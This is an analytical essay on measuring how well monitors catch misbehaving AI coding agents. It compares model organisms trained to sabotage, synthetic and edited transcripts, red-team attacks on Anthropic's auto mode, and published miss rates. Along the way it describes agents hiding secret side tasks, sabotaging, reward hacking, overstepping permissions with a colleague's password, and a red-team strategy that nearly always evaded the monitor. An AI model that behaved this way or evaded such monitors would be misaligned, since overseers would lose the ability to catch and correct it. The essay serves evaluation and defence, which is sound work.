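The three Sonnet 4.5 saboteurs did not try to evade the audit. A researcher had two hours to distinguish them from two benign models and classified all five correctly. The automated agent, working alone, identified only one saboteur. It almost always recognised sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging its scores over about 2,100 transcripts hid the evidence. The benign models made this worse because they also behaved more erratically than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. A monitor that judges sessions one at a time avoids the averaging problem, so it should find overt sabotage comparatively easy to detect.

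Another organism put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file, a document in which an agent keeps notes from one session to the next. Anthropic had chosen this behaviour because it would be hard to find in an audit, and the audit did miss it. The monitor detected the harmful behaviour, but a monitor only has to recognise misbehaviour, whereas an audit has to create the conditions for it. Anyone who ran this organism in fresh sessions would collect no examples of misbehaviour and might conclude that the training had failed.

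Anthropic then tested a monitor that would watch Mythos Preview on the three Sonnet 4.5 saboteurs, and the monitor flagged all three. These positives came from an older and much less capable model than Mythos Preview.

### Old weights or new weights

A monitor that misses sabotage by a deliberately misaligned version of an older, weaker model will probably miss similar sabotage by the new model. Catching the older model is less informative, because the new one may hide the same act better. In METR's side-task tests, more capable agents generally evaded the monitors more often.

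Anthropic says that the difference between Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4 significantly limits its confidence that the findings from those four organisms apply to Mythos Preview. It also says that capability increased more from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between previous releases. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task unnoticed, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Success was still rare, but the increase suggests that an organism built on Mythos Preview could keep more out of its reasoning than the Sonnet 4.5 saboteurs did.

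Rebuilding the organism from the new weights would address this. The developer can reuse the old prompts, documents and tasks, but should be careful about reusing the old organism's answers as demonstrations. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares two ways of training a small Qwen model to show a trait such as self-preservation. One used training examples that GPT-4.1 had rewritten, and the other used examples that the Qwen model had rewritten itself. The paper reports that the model kept more of its ability on hard science questions when it trained on its own rewrites, but showed the trait less strongly.

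So the new model should ideally write its own demonstrations, but it may refuse. The developer could first train a version that refuses less, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for its secret-task tests. Besides the training, people have to label the new transcripts and check the misaligned version's style and abilities, and they need a secure sandbox for a capable model trained to do damage. All this work falls around the launch, when the developer probably has the least time.

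The developer can run deliberately misaligned versions of the old and new models on the same tasks and compare the monitor's recall on each. Since the intended failure is the same, a large drop would suggest that the new model's misbehaviour is harder to recognise. But two versions trained by the same method can also differ by chance, so it helps to train several copies of each. If recall on three copies of the old model's misaligned version ranges from 0.80 to 0.92, a recall of 0.82 on one copy of the new model's isn't evidence of a drop.

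Earlier versions of the new model may be a better source of misbehaviour than deliberately misaligned ones. All the severe incidents in which Anthropic saw Mythos Preview take excessive measures to finish a task involved versions that predated some of the most effective training fixes. OpenAI reports that partly trained versions of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward, without special prompting. Nobody chose these behaviours, and the weights of these versions are close to the final ones. However, later training may have removed exactly these failures, so their frequency is weak evidence about the released model.

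### How far organisms resemble natural misalignment

Two model organisms can misbehave equally often and still differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. They then looked for the quirks with tools that read a model's internal activity.

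Success varied widely with the training method, the quirk and the original model. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers built them into the model's original training, which is probably closer to how natural faults arise, than when they added them afterwards. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them from another organism's transcripts. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that there is substantial doubt about using current organisms to judge such tools.

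A monitor that reads transcripts could be less sensitive to these differences, but they might still affect it. In a separate check, a language model that saw only sample outputs could almost never guess the quirk, except in a group of submarine models trained on documents, where it guessed correctly moderately often. The training method had affected the visible text as well as the internal activity.

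For a company that wants to know its monitor's recall in deployment, choosing which failure to train into the model is a bigger problem than choosing the training method. The Sonnet 4.5 saboteurs had the goal of harming Anthropic. In the Mythos Preview incidents, the model's goal was to complete the user's task, but it went much too far and in rare cases seemed to cover this up. A monitor that looks for hostile intent could catch every saboteur and miss an agent that deletes other people's work to complete its task.

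Anthropic's experience supports this concern. Its audits had caught most of the organisms, yet Anthropic says its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models later showed in the cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests aimed at these behaviours, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. A developer can likewise base its next organism on misbehaviour it has already seen. If its logs show agents overstepping their permissions when they get stuck, training a copy of the model on tasks that reward this would give more relevant positives than training another one to be hostile to the company.

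## Writing or editing transcripts that show misbehaviour

A company that can't train a misaligned copy of its coding agent can write transcripts of misbehaviour or edit real transcripts to include it. Neither method requires access to the model's weights, and the company can choose which failures to cover.

Researchers have turned to this method when they couldn't find enough natural failures. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) describes a search through benchmark runs of computer-use agents that found 158 misaligned actions no attacker had provoked. Only about a sixth of these counted as harmful unintended behaviour. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that agents doing machine-learning research rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, and that the cheating that did occur was of only a few kinds.

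### Generating a whole transcript

In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues describe a method called STRIDE. One language model writes an entire session, including the user's request, the agent's commands and the output of tools that never ran. The steps are:

1. The researchers pick a scenario from lists of 77 settings, 376 user tasks and 73 misaligned objectives, grouped so that they fit together. The scenario also states whether the agent hides what it does and whether it succeeds. For a harmless transcript, they leave the objective blank.
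2. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the transcript. For covert misbehaviour, its prompt forbids any mention of the hidden objective, even in the agent's reasoning.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the transcript came from a real agent, gives its reasons and rates the realism from 1 to 10.
4. If the rating is below 7, Gemini rewrites the transcript to address those reasons. Most transcripts pass within three or four rounds, and the researchers discard any that still fail after 15.
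5. Gemini marks the messages that contain the misbehaviour.
6. Claude Sonnet 4 checks the marked messages against the scenario, and the researchers keep only transcripts with a perfect score on every criterion.

The marks from step 5 let a company check whether the monitor flagged a session for the right reason. They also make step 6 easier than the monitor's job, because the checking model is told what the misbehaviour is. If it had to find the misbehaviour unaided, it would reject transcripts whose misbehaviour it missed. A similar monitor would probably miss the same ones, so rejecting them would make its measured recall too high.

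Storf and colleagues built a second method, Gloom, which uses two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. One plays an agent with a secret goal, and the other makes up the results of the agent's commands. These sessions are longer than STRIDE's, with a median of about 21,800 tokens (word fragments) compared with 4,500. Gloom can also produce harmless sessions in which the agent is clumsy or makes honest mistakes. These help measure the false positive rate, because a monitor that treats every error as sabotage will flag many of them.

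### Choosing a monitor with synthetic transcripts

Storf and colleagues generated 1,000 transcripts with each method and used them to choose among 45 monitors, made by combining 15 prompts with three language models. They then tested the monitors they chose on 7,500 sessions from ControlArena, UK AISI's collection of sandbox tasks, in which agents run real commands. The monitors didn't see the agents' reasoning.

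The researchers measured performance by partial AUROC, which here is a monitor's average recall across false positive rates from 0% to 20%. A perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.1. The monitor chosen on STRIDE transcripts scored 0.866, the one chosen on Gloom transcripts scored 0.853, and one chosen and refined on separate ControlArena sessions scored 0.81. Synthetic transcripts were therefore at least as useful for choosing a monitor as sessions from the test environments, although the researchers did only limited tuning in that comparison.

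With one exception, more tuning on the synthetic transcripts left results on ControlArena unchanged or made them worse, apparently because the monitors had adapted to quirks of the synthetic text. Scores also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In a smaller experiment with the open model Kimi K2.6 as the monitor, the best of the 15 prompts scored 0.99 on command-line tasks but 0.75 on tasks where the agent edits code that controls how it runs or is evaluated.

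These results support using synthetic transcripts to choose a monitor, which is easier than using them to measure recall. Suppose three monitors would catch 50%, 60% and 70% of real failures. A synthetic set on which they catch 80%, 88% and 95% ranks them correctly, but a company that believed the 95% figure would expect the third monitor to miss 5% of real failures when it would miss 30%.

The ControlArena sessions aren't natural failures either, because the researchers instructed the agents to carry out a harmful side task and then removed the instruction from the transcript. They kept an instructed session only if a script confirmed that the side task had succeeded. This excluded about 49% of the instructed sessions, so the results don't cover failed attempts.

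### Removing the instruction that caused the behaviour

A researcher can make these transcripts by adding the side task to the agent's system prompt, letting the agent work with real tools, and then restoring the original system prompt in the saved transcript. The session should be more coherent than one that a model made up, because one model wrote all of the agent's output in order and the tool results are real. But the agent's text often shows that it was told to do the side task.

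The AISI researchers found that instructed agents tend to announce their actions, for example by saying they have finished the main task and will now start the side task. The agents also tend to sound as if they were helping the user, which the researchers thought made the transcripts unrealistic. The researchers distinguished four grades of openness. The table adds an example of each for a coding agent, with invented figures for how common each grade is and how often the monitor catches it.

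| What the agent's text reveals | Example | Share of synthetic set | Share of real failures | Monitor's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experiment itself | "Now for the side task" | 40% | 0% | 1.00 |
| The harmful goal | "I'll delete this test so nobody sees it fail" | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |
| A cover story | "This test looks outdated" | 20% | 30% | 0.50 |
| Nothing | The agent deletes the test without comment | 10% | 60% | 0.30 |
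| **Overall recall** | | **0.80** | **0.42** | |

The monitor catches the same share of each grade in both cases. Its recall on the synthetic set is almost twice as high because 70% of those agents openly admit what they are doing. Nobody knows the true shares for a new model, though it will probably admit some real failures openly too, as happened in some of the simulated attacks that Järviniemi and colleagues studied. The company should grade each positive and report recall for each grade.

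Researchers can have another model rewrite the revealing passages, as METR did for MALT. This gives them more control over what the agent reveals. But a rewritten transcript no longer shows whether the agent could keep its plan out of its reasoning while it worked.

A company can also delete the reasoning from the transcripts and score them again. Storf and colleagues found that seeing the reasoning helped monitors when the agent revealed the side task in its reasoning but not in its actions. Deleting the reasoning doesn't remove every admission, however. Monitors that saw only actions sometimes caught agents because of revealing comments or names in the agents' code.

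### When the instruction and the behaviour don't match

*Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* initially labelled every instructed session as a positive and every uninstructed one as harmless, but found these labels unreliable. Some instructed agents ignored or refused the side task, and some uninstructed agents made up test results or ran only the tests that passed and then claimed success.

The researchers therefore relabelled the sessions. They labelled a session positive if they could verify that an instructed agent had completed its side task. Otherwise, a language model that knew the side task looked for an attempt, and a person decided the cases where it found no attempt. For uninstructed sessions, the researchers used several language-model prompts to search for misbehaviour, and people made the final decision.

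The researchers acknowledge that this can make monitors look better than they are. Suppose the uninstructed sessions contain 20 real failures. The labelling model flags 12, and the monitor catches the same 12 but misses the other 8. The company adds only those 12 to its set as positives, so the monitor appears to catch every failure. The other 8 are counted as harmless sessions that the monitor correctly left alone. People can find such errors by reading a random sample of the sessions that the labelling model labelled harmless.

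The project chose its monitor on sabotage tasks from four ControlArena settings and tested it on SWEBench, a collection of real software bugs, where the researchers had prompted agents to cheat. The monitor's AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the LEMON experiments, was 99.3% on the ControlArena sessions and 93.9% on SWEBench. When a positive session was paired with a harmless one, the monitor therefore ranked the two in the wrong order 0.7% of the time on ControlArena and 6.1% of the time on SWEBench.

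AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. The researchers found this convenient because Google's models tended to give higher suspicion scores than OpenAI's, so each monitor would have needed its own threshold. But a company eventually has to choose a threshold, and AUROC doesn't determine recall there. For example, two monitors could both have an AUROC of 95%. The first scores 90% of positives above every harmless session and can't distinguish the rest from harmless ones. The second scores every positive above 95% of harmless sessions but below the remaining 5%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first monitor's recall is about 90% and the second's is zero.

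The drop from 99.3% to 93.9% doesn't show how a change of agent would affect the monitor's score. The researchers had picked the monitor for its high score on the ControlArena sessions, so some decline was likely on any new data. The type of misbehaviour also changed, from sabotage to cheating on tests. The researchers left out SWEBench sessions that reviewers found were mislabelled, instead of correcting the labels. This removed some of the agents' unprompted misbehaviour, which would have been the most realistic part of the test.

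### Inserting a failure into a real session

A company can also start from a session in which its new agent behaved well. Li and colleagues did this for HackBench, a set of transcripts of research agents that cheat to improve their scores. Suppose a company wants to insert test tampering into a session of 200 commands:

1. It picks a real session in which the agent fixed a bug honestly, and a point where tampering would make sense.
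2. It inserts a command that deletes the one failing test.
3. It updates only the later outputs that the deletion would have changed. A test run that reported 212 passes and one failure now reports 212 passes and no failures.

In HackBench, a language model made these changes. Two other models then checked that the inserted commands were cheating and that the later outputs were consistent with them, and people decided the cases where the two models disagreed. A company with a working copy of the agent's environment could instead rerun the commands and record the real outputs.

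An edited transcript keeps most of the real session, including its length. The median HackBench transcript has more than a million characters and 264 commands, one of which is cheating. Monitors had to identify the cheating commands by number. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an average F1 score of 64.88 out of 100. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged commands that were cheating. HackBench mixes 128 edited transcripts with 41 natural ones, so the score doesn't measure performance on inserted failures alone. All 169 transcripts contain cheating, so they can't be used to measure how often a monitor would flag a clean session.

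A weakness of this method is that the agent continues as if it had never cheated, because Li and colleagues left the original commands unchanged. An agent that had really cheated might have tried several other things first or mentioned the deletion in its final report. A monitor could miss the inserted command because this context is absent, or flag it because it seems out of place. To check for the second effect, the company can insert harmless commands into other sessions in the same way. If the monitor flags 6% of these edited sessions but only 1% of untouched ones, it is probably reacting to the editing.

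### Apollo Research's test of auto mode

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a pilot to test auto mode, the monitor that blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding agent. According to Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the pilot included inserting failures of varying severity into real sessions. Anthropic says the pilot lasted two weeks and used three datasets, covering broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats.

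Apollo Research gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that auto mode had missed. Anthropic then improved the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

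Across the shared and held-out attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This may make auto mode look better than it is, because Anthropic had used the shared attacks to improve it. If the old version also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, it would have missed 120 of every 1,000. The new version would catch about 60 of those but miss about 18 of the 880 that the old version caught, for a miss rate of 7.8%. On that assumption, most of the improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen.

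Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Apollo Research designed the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic considers them more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted. The real miss rate could be lower, because ordinary failures aren't chosen for being hard to catch. It could also be higher, because a well-meaning agent that oversteps its permissions may look less suspicious than one that steals data.

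### Checking a synthetic set

Before using synthetic transcripts to measure recall, the company should check how closely they resemble the new model's real ones. It can train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart, using part of each, and measure its AUROC on the rest. A result near 50% means this classifier can't distinguish them, though a better one might. The comparison should use only harmless sessions, or the parts of sessions before any misbehaviour, because otherwise the classifier could succeed by detecting the misbehaviour.

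A language model can also judge pairs, but a high error rate doesn't show that the synthetic sessions are indistinguishable from real ones. *TRACER* (2026), a paper on how agents find the right software tools, reports that a judge comparing real and synthetic sessions picked the synthetic one as human-authored in 57.0% of retail pairs and 68.9% of telecom pairs. If there were enough telecom pairs to rule out chance, the two kinds of session differ in a way that affects the judge's choice, and reversing its answers would identify the real session 68.9% of the time.

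Approval from human readers is also weak evidence of realism. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students with experience in agent safety rated the realism of synthetic sessions at an average of 4.09 out of 5. The paper still warns against assuming that the sessions are distributed like real ones. One likely difference is that the simulated users put all the background into a single request, while real users may write shorter requests or spread them over several messages. Each session can look plausible on its own even if the set is unlike real traffic. *SynAE* (2026) offers a framework for comparing whole sets of agent transcripts, including their tool calls and final outputs.

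If the classifier finds a difference, the company can correct it and run the monitor again. Some differences won't affect recall, but a difference in length probably will, because a monitor that finds a failure among 12 messages may miss it among 264 commands.

The tool outputs also have to be consistent with each other. In one STRIDE transcript, an agent reports 1,250 entries in a file, finds 58 duplicates and correctly ends up with 1,192. A script can check this kind of arithmetic, whether files exist before the agent reads them, and whether timestamps are in order. Edited sessions also need their raw text checked for traces of editing like those Wang and colleagues found.

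Near-copies are another common problem. A generator may produce the same failure many times with different file names, and 40 versions of one deletion provide far less information than 40 different failures. *TRACER* includes an automatic test for copies, and over 99% of its synthetic sessions passed it. For agent failures, the company should replace names and paths with placeholders and then compare the harmful commands.

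Finally, an expert should read a sample of the transcripts and say whether the monitor should flag each one. For example, in the STRIDE transcript with the duplicates, the agent is testing two models on a set of safety questions. Where a question appears twice, it keeps the version marked as easier and tells the user. The researchers label this deliberate manipulation because the scenario required it. An expert who saw only the transcript might call it a poor decision that the agent openly disclosed.

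Apollo Research's experience raises similar questions about inserted failures. An agent may write a risky script an hour before running it, and the company has to decide which step the monitor should flag. It also has to decide what counts as permission from the user. If the user in the original session told the agent to "clean up everything", an inserted deletion may not be a violation.

### Starting from the new model's own failures

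Of STRIDE's 77 settings, 21 are malicious or futuristic, such as a dark web marketplace. A company whose agent fixes billing software has little use for these. Storf and colleagues suggest that basing synthetic transcripts on realistic deployment patterns could help monitors generalise. The best starting point for a transcript is any failure the new model has already produced.

Suppose the logs contain a session in which the agent couldn't get permission to change a database, so it used another employee's saved password. The company first describes the failure in general terms, as an agent without access using someone else's. It then looks for harmless sessions of the new model where the agent also lacked access, and works out what the same failure would look like in each. *When Actions Go Off-Task* uses a similar method, specifying only an unintended objective and then turning it into concrete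 actions based on the task and the state of the computer. This approach produces more varied failures than pasting the same command into every session.

Ideally, the new model writes the inserted messages, using some of its earlier messages as a guide to style. If it refuses, another model can write them, but the monitor may react to the change of style. Storf and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Pro as STRIDE's generator partly because it rarely refused.

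The company should record which real failure each synthetic one came from, and keep all versions of one failure together when it divides the set between tuning and testing the monitor. Otherwise, recall will look too high. The versions also can't reveal a new class of failure. A hundred transcripts based on the password incident may give a good estimate of recall on borrowed access, but they provide no evidence about false reports of success.

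### How a realism filter can remove unfamiliar failures

Filtering out unrealistic transcripts can remove the failures that the company wants to test. In an early version of STRIDE, the model that judged realism often flagged the misbehaviour itself as unrealistic. The generator then removed it, which left transcripts that were more realistic but contained no failure. The researchers solved this by telling both models to ignore the misaligned actions when judging or improving realism.

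The same thing can happen less noticeably when a filter rejects whole transcripts. A language model judges realism by what it has seen before, so it may reject a kind of failure just because it is new. For example, an agent in UK AISI's tests used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. Before July 2026, a filter might well have rejected a story like that.

Suppose a company generates 100 familiar failures and 100 unfamiliar ones, and its monitor catches 90 of the first group and 40 of the second. Overall recall is 0.65. The filter then keeps 90 familiar failures and only 30 unfamiliar ones. Even if recall within each group stays the same, overall recall rises to about 0.78. If, within each group, the filter also tends to reject the failures the monitor misses, the increase will be larger.

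To limit this, the company can have the filter judge only the parts of the transcript without the failure, such as the user's request and the ordinary tool outputs. It should also keep the rejected transcripts and run the monitor on them. If recall is much lower on these than on the accepted transcripts, a person should read a sample and restore any that contain a believable failure. The company can also test the filter directly on the new model's real failures. If the filter rejects 6 out of 20 as unrealistic, it is too strict.

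## How one monitor scores on examples from different sources

A company that collects failures from several sources and runs its monitor on each group will usually get a different recall for each, and then has to work out whether the source caused the differences. We can examine this in published results for Anthropic's monitors over Claude Mythos Preview, for auto mode in Claude Code, and for the classifier that the AISI researchers built on Claude Sonnet 4. Recall varied widely in all three cases, but the groups of examples differed in much more than their source.

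### Anthropic's monitors over Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published tests of two monitors that check its employees' past sessions with Mythos Preview. Both run on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The completion-only monitor reads one piece of the agent's output at a time, including the agent's reasoning, and gives a verdict without reasoning first. The prompt+completion monitor also reads what came before that output. Anthropic revised the document on 10 April, but the results for both monitors did not change.

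The completion-only monitor flags 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic. It scored as follows on four groups of positives:

| Positives | How Anthropic got them | Unit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | Three Sonnet 4.5 models trained to sabotage Anthropic | Conversation | 3 of 3 |
| SHADE-Arena, reasoning only | A model attempted a secret side task, and researchers picked stealthy runs | Conversation | 96% |
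| SHADE-Arena, edited reasoning | As above, with direct discussion of the side goal removed | Conversation | 97% |
| Synthetic reasoning | A model that rarely refuses played a misaligned character | Single completion | 72% |

The monitor seems much worse at catching synthetic reasoning than organisms, but the two scores are counted differently. An organism's conversation counts as caught if the monitor flags any part of it, whereas the monitor has only one chance to flag each synthetic example. If the monitor had an independent 72% chance of catching each misaligned completion, it would flag about 98% of conversations with three of them. Real misses are probably not independent, because a monitor that overlooks one completion may overlook similar ones for the same reason. Even so, this difference in counting could explain most of the gap.

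Recall also depends on how the examples are labelled. Anthropic found that the monitor sometimes missed cases where the model considered a misaligned action in its reasoning and then rejected it. Anthropic wanted the monitor to catch the clear cases, so it counted them as positives. If it had counted only misaligned actions, the monitor's recall on the same text would have been higher.

Anthropic tested two versions of the prompt+completion monitor. The earlier one gave its verdict immediately, and the later one reasoned first. Both could read the agent's reasoning.

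| Positives | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Real sessions with reckless or insecure actions | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Transcripts people made in an internal red-team exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| METR: medium-effort human attacks | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| METR: attacks written by a model | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
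| METR: best human attack | about 0% | about 0% |
| SHADE-Arena side tasks, agent without reasoning | 89% | 94% |
| SHADE-Arena side tasks, agent with reasoning | 94% | 97% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, 69 side tasks that Mythos Preview completed | 70% | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard, 20 examples run three times each | 90% | 87% |
| *Ordinary internal traffic flagged* | *0.3%* | *1%* |

The METR rows count attack strategies or groups of attacks, not transcripts. A score of 5 out of 10 means that five of the ten mostly failed to get past the monitor.

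The later version did better on most groups, but it also flagged more than three times as much ordinary traffic, so some of the gain might come from flagging more of everything rather than from better detection. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to set both versions to flag the same share of traffic and run them on the positives again.

Real reckless actions are the only group in the table that came from ordinary use. The later version caught five of the seven, down from six, but a difference of one transcript isn't evidence that the monitor got worse. A monitor that catches 90% of such actions would miss two or more out of seven about 15% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for five out of seven is about 29% to 96%.

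The monitor may itself have found some of these seven sessions, which would make its recall look too high. Anthropic says only that people or other systems had often flagged such actions.

Red-teaming produced both the highest and the lowest results. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found a strategy that almost always worked against both versions. But the monitor caught 14 of 15 groups of attacks written by a model that had received varying amounts of detail about that strategy.

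The staff member mostly refined the METR attacks against the earlier version, which could have favoured the later one. But Anthropic says the attacks that fooled only the earlier version were found without refinement against either, so the improvement from 5 to 7.5 is not just a result of fitting attacks to the earlier monitor's weaknesses.

### What Anthropic rebuilt for each model

Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 described a pilot test of a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) repeated the results the same month. The table compares the positives in the pilot test with those for Mythos Preview. The April results are for the later prompt+completion monitor, except those for the organisms, which are for the completion-only monitor.

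| Kind of positive | February, for Opus 4.6 | April, for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | None | 7 sessions, 5 flagged |
| Transcripts that people made or edited | 5 edited real sessions, all flagged | 5 red-team transcripts, all flagged, and METR's human attacks |
| Runs in control test environments | 37 (100% flagged) and 46 (98% flagged) | SHADE-Arena (94% and 97% flagged) and 69 runs in Minimal-LinuxBench (93% flagged) |
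| Model organisms | None | 3, all flagged |
| Synthetic transcripts | 187 (91% flagged) | Number not given (100% flagged) |

The February set contained nothing that Anthropic identified as misbehaviour by Opus 4.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the 37 runs, and the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented the tool results in the synthetic transcripts. Good recall on these examples showed that the monitor could recognise several kinds of attack, but gave little evidence of whether Opus 4.6's own failures would look similar.

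For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested the monitor on the model's own attempts as well as on synthetic transcripts. The earlier version of the monitor caught 92% of the synthetic transcripts but only 70% of the 69 side tasks that Mythos Preview completed in Minimal-LinuxBench, so testing only on synthetic transcripts would have given Anthropic less reason to worry about that version. The gap may not be due only to the source of the examples, because the 69 runs include only successful attempts and cover different tasks. The model was also following instructions, so the runs don't show how it would misbehave unprompted.

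The five red-team transcripts from April could be the five edited sessions from February, although Anthropic describes them differently. If they are the same, both monitors caught all five, and the result is a small regression test rather than new evidence about Mythos Preview.

The rise from 91% to 100% on synthetic transcripts doesn't show that monitoring improved between the two models. Anthropic had changed the monitor and probably the transcripts. It also reported the February monitor's output as roughly 10,000 flags a week, not as a share of traffic, so the thresholds can't be compared.

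Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, the prompt+completion monitor now runs on Claude Opus 4.8, while the completion-only monitor still runs on Opus 4.6. The summary gives no recall figures for either monitor, so we can't tell from it which examples Anthropic replaced. The April results for the prompt+completion monitor shouldn't be applied to August, because that monitor now runs on a different model.

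The monitored traffic has also changed. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. The added sessions may contain a different mix of failures, which could change overall recall.

### Four miss rates for auto mode

Auto mode decides whether a coding agent may go ahead with an action, so its results count individual actions. Published miss rates range from 5.7% to 81%:

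| Examples | Published | Number | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside the company | March 2026 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands inserted into permission requests | August 2026 | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions | March 2026 | 52 | 17% |
| Actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | April 2026 | 253, including harmless ones | 81% |

The first three results come from Anthropic. The last comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent test of auto mode.

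These tests use different definitions of a dangerous action. An agent is overeager when it goes further than the user allowed in order to finish the job, for example by deleting a colleague's branch while tidying up its own. To recognise this, the monitor has to judge what the user allowed. Trying to send private data to an outside address is usually wrong whatever the user asked for. The 1,053 inserted commands are the clearly dangerous ones that a vendor showed to human testers, and no agent had proposed them.

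*Measuring the Permission Gate* used 128 requests for routine server and software maintenance. Each made the user's general aim clear but left some details unspecified, such as which items to delete or how much risk to accept. The researchers decided in advance which actions each request permitted. Their labels therefore depend on how they interpreted their own deliberately ambiguous instructions, and a reasonable user might disagree in some cases.

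The tests also differ in how much of the system they cover. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the user's project without sending those edits to the language model that judges riskier actions. In the independent test, 93 of the 253 actions were edits of this kind, so the model never judged them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* still counts the harmful ones as misses, which is right for a company that wants to know how much protection auto mode gives. Only the other 160 actions test how well the model recognises danger. The miss rate on those was still about 70%, so the difference in coverage explains only a small part of the gap from Anthropic's 17%.

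Among the same 160 actions, auto mode missed 70% of the forbidden ones, so it blocked about 30% of them. It also wrongly blocked about 32% of the permitted ones. It was therefore no better than chance at telling the two apart, and a lower threshold alone wouldn't have solved the problem. The tasks were designed to make this distinction difficult, so the result doesn't mean that auto mode misses 81% of dangerous actions in ordinary work.

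The version of auto mode may differ too. Anthropic's March and August results are five months apart, and the company revised the monitor after Apollo Research's pilot. Comparing the 11% and 17% doesn't establish whether auto mode improved, because both the date and the examples changed.

The March results are the easiest to compare because Anthropic published them together for one system. The monitor missed about 9 of the 52 real actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30% for its miss rate. The interval for the synthetic attempts is roughly 4% to 7%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But all the real examples were overeager actions and all the synthetic ones were data theft, so the gap could come from the source, the failure class or both.

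The interval for the inserted commands is about 9% to 13%, which overlaps with the interval for the real actions. The 9% to 13% range assumes that the 1,053 commands were all different. If the vendor reused a few dozen commands with small changes, the true uncertainty is greater.

### AISI's classifier on METR's reward hacking

The AISI researchers tested their classifier on examples of misbehaviour from several sources. Its recall ranged from 0% on one source to 85% on another. Recall was 7% on real reward hacking that METR had found in its own test runs.

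That last figure seems to conflict with METR's results on MALT, where the best monitors caught 87% of unprompted reward hacking. The thresholds were very different, however:

| Monitor | Positives | Approximate false positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's classifier | Source with the lowest result | 0.1% | 0% |
| AISI's classifier | METR's real reward hacking | 0.1% | 7% |
| AISI's classifier | Source with the highest result | 0.1% | 85% |
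| METR's best monitors | Unprompted reward hacking in MALT | 5% | 87% |

AISI set its threshold using 3 of about 3,000 examples, which corresponds to a false positive rate of 0.1% if all three were harmless. METR's monitors could raise about fifty times as many false alarms. Many of the reward hacks that AISI's classifier missed may have scored high enough to be flagged under METR's rule.

A threshold set using only three examples is also unstable. If 3 of 3,000 harmless transcripts exceed it, the true false positive rate could be from about 0.02% to 0.3%. With another sample of the same size, the researchers might have chosen a noticeably different threshold and measured a different recall on every source.

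The three highest-scoring examples may not have been harmless. When the researchers read transcripts flagged at a looser threshold, most were ambiguous or real misbehaviour. If any of the three were real misbehaviour, the researchers set the threshold higher than a 0.1% false positive rate required. The classifier's recall on METR's reward hacking at that rate would then be above 7%, though by how much is unknown.

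Another factor is that the classifier is meant to detect intentional misbehaviour, and a model that exploits a loophole in a test may appear to be trying hard to complete its task. Someone trying to catch cheating would count such a transcript as a miss, but someone trying to catch models with hostile aims might not. The 7% therefore shows that this classifier, at this threshold, is unsuitable for finding reward hacking, but not that monitors in general catch synthetic failures and miss real ones.

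### Why the figures differ

Failure class is probably the most important explanation, because it differs in nearly every comparison between sources. A difference in class can make source seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of data theft and 80% of overeager actions, whether the examples are real or synthetic. If a company's real examples are all overeager actions and its synthetic ones are 90% data theft and 10% overeager actions, the monitor's recall will be 80% on the real set and 93.5% on the synthetic one. The gap comes entirely from the mix of classes, so the company would be wrong to conclude that synthetic transcripts are too easy.

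Where a monitor reads the agent's reasoning, recall may differ between sources because instructed agents and model organisms often state their plans openly. In the SHADE-Arena test, though, recall was 96% before researchers removed direct discussion of the side goal and 97% after, so the monitor evidently didn't need those passages. The effect could be larger in ordinary runs, because the researchers had already picked stealthy ones, which may have contained little open discussion to remove. Openness can't explain much of the spread in auto mode's results, because auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March, sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own explanations.

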